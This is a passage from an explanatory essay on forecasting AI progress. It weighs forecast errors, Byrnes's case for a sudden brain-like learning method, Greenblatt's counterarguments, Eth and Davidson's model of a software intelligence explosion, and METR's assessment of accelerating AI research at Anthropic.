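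Progress would return to the old rate only if something other than compute slowed the new paradigm. Developers might need years to collect suitable data or to learn how to train the new models at large scale, as they did with the transformer. This is plausible, but it depends on how hard the next idea will be to refine, which the trend doesn't show.

### How recent forecasts turned out

The years since reasoning models appeared offer a partial test, because many people recorded forecasts after this large new idea had arrived but before anyone knew how far it would go. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared such forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little progress. The general public underestimated it the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting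 world events. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

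In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old pace, so Todd often forecast something halfway between. He partly blames this for his errors, since progress continued at the faster pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the old rate was 8 points a year and the new one is 15. A forecast halfway between, at 11.5 points a year, would be 7 points too low after two years.

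A forecast halfway between the two trends was a sensible average for someone who thought them about equally likely, but, like the sixfold forecast in the worked example, it was almost certain to be wrong. Giving a probability to each trend would have been more useful, because people preparing for the faster one would have known how seriously to take it.

The direction of these errors is some evidence that the older trend did not already include an advance like reasoning. But all the forecasts covered the same 18 months and the same few companies, so together they amount to little more than one observation. Many of the forecasters also weren't extrapolating a trend.

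Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in another survey the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but they were 12.6 percentage points too low on simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd's own forecast for the time horizon at an 80% success rate was six hours by the end of 2026, which looked on track in October. Most people expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

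### Ideas unlike any in the data

All the calculations so far assume that the next large insight will resemble earlier ones, at least in having a measurable size. If the old method levels off below the capability in question, no amount of compute will get it there, so the new idea has no finite compute-equivalent gain. It therefore can't appear on the trend, even as an unusually large step.

Lin's *Biological anchors external review* raises a version of this problem with Cotra's forecast. The designs of 2022 might not scale to human-level AI. To show that researchers would find a better one in time, a forecaster would have to describe a set of possible designs that is small enough to search efficiently and contains one that works. Nobody knows how to do that, so nobody can calculate how long the search would take.

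The record only loosely limits how common these ideas can be. Suppose there has been none since AlexNet, 14 years ago. If they arrived once every ten years on average, there would still be a 25% chance of a gap that long. An average of one every 30 years would fit the record better, and would give a 15% chance of one in the next five years. Measurements of language models can't narrow this much, because they describe progress within the paradigm that such an idea would replace. Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm, bases his case on the human brain instead.

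## The case for a breakthrough outside the trend

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, Steven Byrnes argues that AI takeoff will be sudden (Byrnes, 2025). "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or months. By superintelligence, Byrnes means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He believes that language models will never reach that level, whatever developers add to them. He expects somebody to find a learning method closer to the brain's, probably within 5 to 25 years. He thinks AI built with that method would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run.

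His argument needs four things to be true. A much better learning method has to exist. It has to work with little compute and without copying huge amounts of human text. It has to stay obscure until it can do something that language models can't, and very little work can remain after that. The argument doesn't require AI to improve itself at any stage, so the new method would be a triggering insight in the full sense.

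### The argument from the brain

Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. Eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, which evolved for life on the savannah, and people later used it, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets. He argues that the design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. He thinks most of the ability comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. There are dozens of theories about what the layers do, but they contradict one another, and simulations based on them have no practical use.

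The brain proves that some algorithm can do all this, but that algorithm may not be very different from those AI companies already use. One commenter cited Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. Millidge also argued that most progress comes from data. The commenter added that several rival designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, as if they shared a bottleneck. Another reader, who had worked on models of deeper brain regions, thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack counterparts to the other parts of the brain.

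If that reader is right, developers could attach the missing parts to the best language model they have, and the result might resemble the arrival of reasoning models. Astral Codex Ten asks how much of a new paradigm AI needs, and compares past ideas to branches of an evolutionary tree. The record since 2012 might be a poor guide to the effect of a method that branched off before modern deep learning.

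Byrnes states his low opinion of language models in the essay without defending it. His example of a task beyond them is founding a company and building it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He also thinks they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gives them a natural ceiling at what people already know. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with a ceiling that low. Running a company lacks the quick checks that let models learn mathematics from their own successes, but the ceiling is clearly higher than he suggested. The interviewer's surprise at how capable Claude Code had become prompted a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, in which he still described brain-like AI as a qualitatively different next generation.

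### Little compute and little imitation

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and to finish in a couple of weeks. That is roughly consistent with his compute estimate, since ten H100s, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 23 days at full speed. But his figures depend on his own view of which computations the brain performs. A commenter estimates the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 15 times the training compute implied by Byrnes's estimate.

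The new method would also learn differently. A language model that sees a phrase in some context during training becomes more likely to produce it in that context, whereas a person who hears a baffling remark will usually ask what it means rather than repeat it. Byrnes points to children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created a sign language. He says a language model trained without any grammatical text would not do the same.

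One reader objected that a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of patient attention from adults, and that there are no known cases of brilliant feral children. Byrnes replied that bright, curious people can teach themselves almost anything from a library or the internet. He suggested that an adequate training environment might need little more than simulated blocks to stack and free access to the web, especially YouTube. This weakens the claim somewhat, since his AI would depend on human knowledge much as a student does. It would need far less text than a language model, but he isn't proposing that it rediscover science alone in a few weeks.

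### Why nobody would have found it yet

The main objection is that such a valuable method would already have been found. Byrnes accepts that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he offers some exceptions: wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and is thickest nearer the hands, where many batters hit the ball.

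Suitcases and bats show that people can overlook an easy idea, but hardly anyone was working full-time on improving them, whereas AI has a huge, well-funded field of researchers. The chain reaction is closer to AI in importance, but Szilard thought of it in 1933, only a year after the discovery of the neutron, so the idea was hardly late. Byrnes recognises that the physics had to come first and suggests that AI may likewise be waiting for some basic understanding, which is a better reply than the suitcase example.

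Backpropagation might have been a better example, because it was in print for decades while prominent researchers dismissed it. But slow computers explain much of that delay, and they can't explain why nobody has yet found the method Byrnes expects. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, which is 15 times what Byrnes thinks a human-level AI needs. His claims are therefore in tension, because the less compute the method requires, the longer people have been able to try it and the stranger it is that nobody has succeeded.

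Cost may be part of the answer. The commenter who estimated lifetime compute put the cost of one such training run at about $200,000 in 2025 and perhaps $30,000 five years later. In 2020 only a few companies could afford many experiments at that scale, and they were mostly busy with language models. On Byrnes's lower estimate, a run would have cost about $13,000 in 2025, so cost will soon become a less convincing explanation.

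Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. No one had proved it despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame, yet he thought the proof might still be simple. An AI has since proved it, so the example no longer shows that language models can't solve such problems, though someone may still find a simple proof.

It also strengthens another objection, that language models will discover the new learning method themselves. Byrnes had expected them to remain research tools, like software libraries and search engines. But he added that he didn't much care who made the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterward.

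### From working to superhuman

A new AI method will get little money or attention until it can do something language models can't, and Byrnes thinks it will be nearly finished by then. He estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research will remain, which 30 people could complete in a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of work at the same stage.

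He starts from the premise that the new AI would not learn by imitating people. Language models quickly become useful by copying people, but it is then unclear how to improve them much further. An AI that has to work everything out for itself starts slowly, but any obstacle that could stop it at the human level would probably have stopped it earlier. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player was hard, and improving it from there was much easier. Developers could then make the new AI larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn. He argues that anyone who expects a slow transition has to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive AI but hold back superhuman AI for years.

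One commenter proposed such a bottleneck. Evolution works by small steps, each of which usually has to be useful, so the brain's method is probably a collection of separate innovations, perhaps 20, each hard to find. Researchers who had found some of them would have a partly working AI and a lot left to do. Byrnes answered that a partial version could be useful without being better than a language model. Another reader noted that people may not copy the brain's parts in the order they evolved. Steam engines developed gradually too, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last.

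The amount of work left when the new method overtakes language models depends on when that happens. If each of the 20 innovations takes 20 person-years and the new method pulls ahead after the 19th, 20 person-years of work remain, which is within Byrnes's range. If it pulls ahead after the tenth, 200 remain. Better language models would be overtaken later, when less work remains, but the gap between them and the finished method would also be smaller.

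### Greenblatt's case for a slower takeoff

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote a long comment on the essay, also thinks language models may need a replacement, and gives a 65% chance that they will be the main route if human-level AI arrives before 2035. He mostly disagrees with the last step of the argument. He argues that before anyone has the complete method, they will have a worse version that they can combine with language models. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet reaching today's models took many years of research.

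He expects the new method to work first at enormous scale. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a far larger cluster should have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research. In his example, the method starts out needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If efficiency tripled every year, matching the brain would take a little over six years.

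Greenblatt also uses past rates of progress to estimate how quickly AI will pass through the human range. He measures ability in standard deviations among people. A skilled professional is two standard deviations above the median and a clearly superhuman AI is 7.5 above, so AI would have to gain 5.5 to get from one level to the other. He expects each tenfold increase in effective compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top human experts, so the full gain would require a 38,000-fold increase. He treats a 400-fold increase as two years of overall AI progress, or 20-fold a year, and at that rate the gain would take three and a half years. But he can imagine a new method adding four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase. At five, a 13-fold increase would be enough, which would take about ten months.

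The calculation assumes that compute grows at its usual pace, but Byrnes's low estimate would allow a much faster increase. If the method first works at 2 × 10²² FLOP, companies that have already done training runs of 10²⁶ could give it 5,000 times as much compute almost at once. Even at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, that would add about 4.4 of the 5.5. If it first works at 10²⁶ FLOP, they could not scale it up so quickly. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how much compute the first impressive version will need.

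Greenblatt thinks having more chips and researchers makes a sudden jump more plausible, as does AI's growing part in research. But he also treats the investment in those chips and researchers as evidence for the gradualist view, by about two to one. That view implied there would be massive investment before the most powerful AI, while the sudden view implied nothing in particular.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thinks jumps in general are more likely, and puts the chance of one worth at least two years of overall progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% before superintelligence. A 400-fold jump from software alone would be slightly larger than the transformer's estimated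 352-fold gain over the LSTM at 2023 scale. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate breakthroughs of that size.

Byrnes replied that adding imitation would probably hold the new method back, just as a person with a reflex to repeat whatever others say would learn less. He roughly compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison favors his own view. Language models would first automate a good deal of human work, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people.

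### What the language-model record adds

During this exchange, Byrnes asked what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published eight months later, gives his own answer and estimates that better learning methods had brought at most a tenfold gain since 2018. He wanted to settle an older dispute. One side holds that researchers soon come close to the best their current method allows, given the available data and hardware. The other holds that any method has many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together make it orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes thinks the small gain since 2018 favors the first side. If a new paradigm followed the same pattern, researchers would soon bring it close to its best possible performance.

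He associates the first school with Christiano, the leading gradualist. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in machine learning within three years. That would be 60 person-years of work to make up for 27 years of progress.

Other evidence favors the second school. Image recognition gives a different picture, a possibility Byrnes mentions but hadn't checked. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, so AlexNet was nowhere near the best possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives Scher's much higher estimates for language models, but those also include data and distillation, which Byrnes counts separately.

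Byrnes's tenfold figure also relies partly on the small-model experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the fact that some gains grow with compute as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future. The tenfold figure also leaves out reasoning training, which matters because an AI that learns by working things out would probably benefit from similar discoveries.

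Even if the first school is right, a new paradigm would lead to a sudden takeoff only if it also needed little compute and data. A method can be close to its best possible efficiency and still be far from superhuman, as language models were in 2018. They improved enormously over the following years, largely because developers gave them more compute and better data. Byrnes assumes that the new paradigm would differ from language models in these two ways, needing little of either, and says this makes a sudden takeoff more likely. These assumptions support his conclusion far more than the history does.

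Byrnes calls the comparison with language models fairly weak evidence in either direction, and that seems right. One reader drew the opposite lesson from the same experiments. On this view, if better algorithms bring only modest gains, AI systems that improve their own software on fixed hardware will soon run out of improvements, and takeoff will be slower. Both inferences can be correct, because Byrnes is writing about the step to a new method and the reader about progress within the current one.

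### Early signs

Byrnes expects little public warning. He thinks that shortly before takeoff, the new method will look like probabilistic programming does today, with a few benchmark wins, some niche uses and little wider interest. Revenue, investment and the Epoch Capabilities Index would continue on their usual trends. The absence of alarming news is therefore not evidence for or against his view.

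Reasoning models arrived very differently. Companies kept releasing better versions, so Epoch AI could detect the acceleration these models caused on three of four measures. On Greenblatt's view, the next paradigm would arrive similarly. Large companies would combine an early, inefficient form of it with language models, and people would see it improve for a year or more before it became cheap.

In Byrnes's scenario, the useful signs would come from small experiments. One would be an AI that learned a language, or a difficult new skill, from about as much experience as a child needs. Another would be a theory of the cortex that produced a simulation with practical uses. How quickly a small system improves with compute would also matter, since a poor method can overtake a good one if it scales better, as the transformer did.

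A false alarm in 2025 shows how careful such checks need to be. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million weights, beat a far larger OpenAI model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. One forum user gave a 75% chance that a model from this line of research would match GPT-4's language ability within six months, with at most a tenth as many weights. The organisation behind ARC-AGI later found that an ordinary transformer did about as well in place of the new design. The result also came from a narrow set of puzzles, and the network had shown no ability in language or programming. A convincing sign would be an improvement that an ordinary transformer could not match and that appeared in several unrelated fields.

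A slower test is whether language models automate AI research. One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that growth in compute and the supply of new text will both slow around 2030. If language models haven't automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, he would take that as strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm. If they have, Byrnes's method may still exist, but AI systems would probably do much of the searching for it.

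## Whether automated research could speed takeoff without a single great insight

A fast takeoff may not need a single great insight. If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, ordinary insights could arrive much faster, and a few months of them might add up to as much progress as one great idea. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask how far this could go if the supply of chips stayed the same. In their account, AI improves through "business as usual" software progress, without a sudden jump in ability.

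### How the loop works

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a developer with enough chips to train such a model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. Perhaps a few hundred thousand people do AI software research, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems. Once AI could do every part of the job, the research workforce could quickly become many times larger.

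The first AI that can do the whole job might be slow and expensive. If it needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But AI would already have sped up research by then. Once it can do 95% of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort.

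Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and automated researchers might shorten this to a month or two. After that, better software lets the same chips run more of these researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

They illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the pair also needs two months, and progress stays exponential. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and later doublings take longer still. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

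The returns to software research, r, describe how quickly the work gets harder. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever done on the problem, doubles. (An improvement in ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.) To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But twice as many researchers are now doing that work, which gives

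time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this ratio is also 1 and the doublings stay evenly spaced. When r is above 1, they get closer together, which is a software intelligence explosion, and when r is below 1, they get further apart.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The formula also gives the time needed for larger gains:

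| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4½ years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2½ months | Under 3 months |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. Even with r at 0.7, below the threshold, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the best systems' recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined, and it would come when AI was already able to do all the research. The threshold matters much more for the few doublings after that.

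The starting speed matters as much as r. If the first doubling took six months instead of one, every time in the table would be six times as long, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about 16 months even with an r of 3.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to train each new AI. At an r of 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days, while large training runs last weeks or months. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient methods would allow shorter runs. They would, but a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a better AI, so the loop would run more slowly than the formula implies.

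### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, because people have been improving AI software for years. They usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples in a year, it has doubled 1.58 times. That same growth gives an r of 1.58 if cumulative research effort doubled once that year, but only 0.79 if it doubled twice.

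Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort and looked at software progress in several areas of AI and computer science. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about software progress. If cumulative effort doubles every year, the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models implies an r of 0.65, while Ho's guess of tenfold a year implies 3.3. Ho notes that the published estimates of r assumed threefold yearly progress. Assuming tenfold instead would roughly double those estimates and make an explosion look considerably more likely.

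The trend also measures the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. If a new method achieves the same ability with half as many weights, the model takes half as much compute to run. By the Chinchilla rule it also needs only half as much text, so it takes a quarter as much compute to train. If all progress were of this kind, running compute would fall only half as fast as training compute on a logarithmic scale, and an r calculated from training compute would be twice as high as it should be. Eth and Davidson expect the two to fall at similar rates, because other improvements, such as distillation, mainly reduce running compute.

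### How the transformer affects the estimate

Estimates of r include past breakthroughs as part of the growth in software efficiency. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that growth came from training transformers with more compute, not from new research. An r calculated from it would then be too high, because it credits researchers with gains they could not repeat on fixed hardware.

This consideration made Ho think an explosion was less likely. He writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that in existing models of an explosion, software progress depends on research effort, or on effort and the compute for experiments, and that none he knows of includes the growth of training runs. AI researchers might discover ideas that help a great deal at the existing scale, but he asks why people haven't already found such ideas if they are easy to find. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated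 research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. He also thinks the objection may apply less to better data, since AI improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

Forethought, a research group that Davidson works with, shows how large the correction might be. Extending the results of Gundlach and colleagues to 2025 gives a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency since 2017, or a doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, or a doubling every 13 months. That roughly halves both the growth rate and r. An estimate of 1.6 for r would become 0.8, changing the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

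Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer itself. If the transformer contributed a factor of 50, the other changes account for about a threefold gain over eight years, or 15% a year. This complicates the claim that automated research needs no great insight, because an r calculated from these gains includes the effect of a very large one. Without the transformer, progress in learning methods looks much too slow to keep the loop going, although gains from data and post-training, which these experiments mostly leave out, might make up the difference.

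Holding compute fixed may remove even more of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a twofold improvement at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

But scale dependence can also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests thinking of each level of compute as opening a new pool of ideas that don't work, or don't look worthwhile, at smaller scales. If training runs grew from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP before AI took over the research, the AIs could start on a pool that people had barely explored. It's hard to infer from what people found at 10¹⁸ FLOP how many good ideas that pool would contain.

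In a reply to the objection on 26 November 2026, Davidson agrees that scale dependence lowers r but expects the effect to be small. A comparison with the LSTM spans many years of growth in compute, while a company's comparison of its new methods with last year's spans only one. In his invented example, holding compute at the earlier year's level reduces the measured gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks companies probably make such comparisons every few months, which would make the bias even smaller.

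On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is about three quarters of a 3.3-fold one, so the correction in this example reduces r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, still well above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Whether the correction can be ignored therefore depends on how far above 1 the original r was, and the published estimates don't settle that.

The correction also doesn't remove all of compute's contribution. Researchers in the example find the 2026 methods while running larger experiments than they could a year earlier, and some of those methods might have looked useless in smaller tests. Retraining with the 2025 compute shows how well the methods work at that scale, but not whether anyone would have found them with that much compute.

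Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data this comparison needs: the scaling curve for their older methods, the performance of the new model, and how well the new methods do with the old amount of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. The first and last would help outsiders estimate research effort, but none of the three gives a compute-equivalent gain, which is the numerator of the fraction.

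### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, compute and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

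The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

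The speed-up is easier to see when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that its progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could argue for that view.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. That leaves some room for nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

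Outsiders can do little to choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. Some public evidence supports the doubling, but the 80% figure rests mostly on METR's judgment.

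The feedback loop in Eth and Davidson's model had not fully started either. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. AI was speeding up human researchers, which is the stage before full automation.

### How much of the speed-up came from compute

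Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's effective compute depends on both training compute and software. If the two used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Other plausible assumptions give a somewhat lower figure, so she uses a range of two to three.

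Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so tripling the rate of software progress with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Her range of a two- to threefold speed-up therefore implies four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which is consistent with her guess, though people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

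METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered a single task and compared two AI models with each other, so it can't confirm a tenfold speed-up over working without AI. But it suggests that a better model can speed up a research task considerably even when people already have a good one.

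Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI deserves credit for. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a formula that Greenblatt had proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Research compute is the compute used for experiments, not final training runs. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have four times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them four times the compute. Software progress then becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this speedup and compute for 45%. Applying the same split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other factors.

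This estimate comes from a model, not from records of how much research compute Anthropic added. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, identifies the model's main weakness as its assumption that each extra unit of compute costs Anthropic the same. In practice, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic will have added less compute, and AI's share will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to bring AI's share back to 80%.

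The two figures may also measure different things. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made them worth running, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and crediting AI with 80% is reasonable. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen with existing compute. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour without adding compute makes progress only about 2.1 times as fast.

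That also raises the threshold for r. If r is measured against labour and research compute together, and compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling of efficiency then comes sooner than the last only if r is above 1/0.55, or roughly 1.8. Many of the estimates that seem to imply an explosion would be below that threshold.

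Better software could bring the threshold back down by reducing the compute that each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency also halved that compute, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and the threshold would again be 1. Eth and Davidson rely on this kind of effect. The effect is probably only partial, because some ideas need large-scale tests. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

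### What a trend from human research leaves out

The published trend for 2012 to 2023 reflects the work of a growing number of human researchers using growing amounts of compute. It includes the effect of the transformer but not of automated research, which had not yet begun. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend and add the effect of automated research without double counting. Someone who starts from Anthropic's progress since October 2025 risks double counting because, if METR is right, AI already contributed a good deal to that progress.

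The value of r can be used to make the allowance. If r is 1.58, software improves threefold in a year when cumulative research effort doubles and ninefold in a year when it quadruples. The threefold trend therefore depends on how quickly effort was growing during the period measured, and software would improve faster if AI greatly increased that effort. How much faster is much less certain, because the estimate of r may be too high for the reasons that Ho and Forethought give, and a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI researchers as well as human ones.

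Automated research would also bring large insights sooner. In the earlier worked example, the chance of at least one 50-fold insight in any two years was 22%. If research went three times as fast and such insights came three times as often, the chance would be 53%. A takeoff that began with many small improvements could then get a very large one partway through, when AI was already doing much of the research and could use the new idea immediately.
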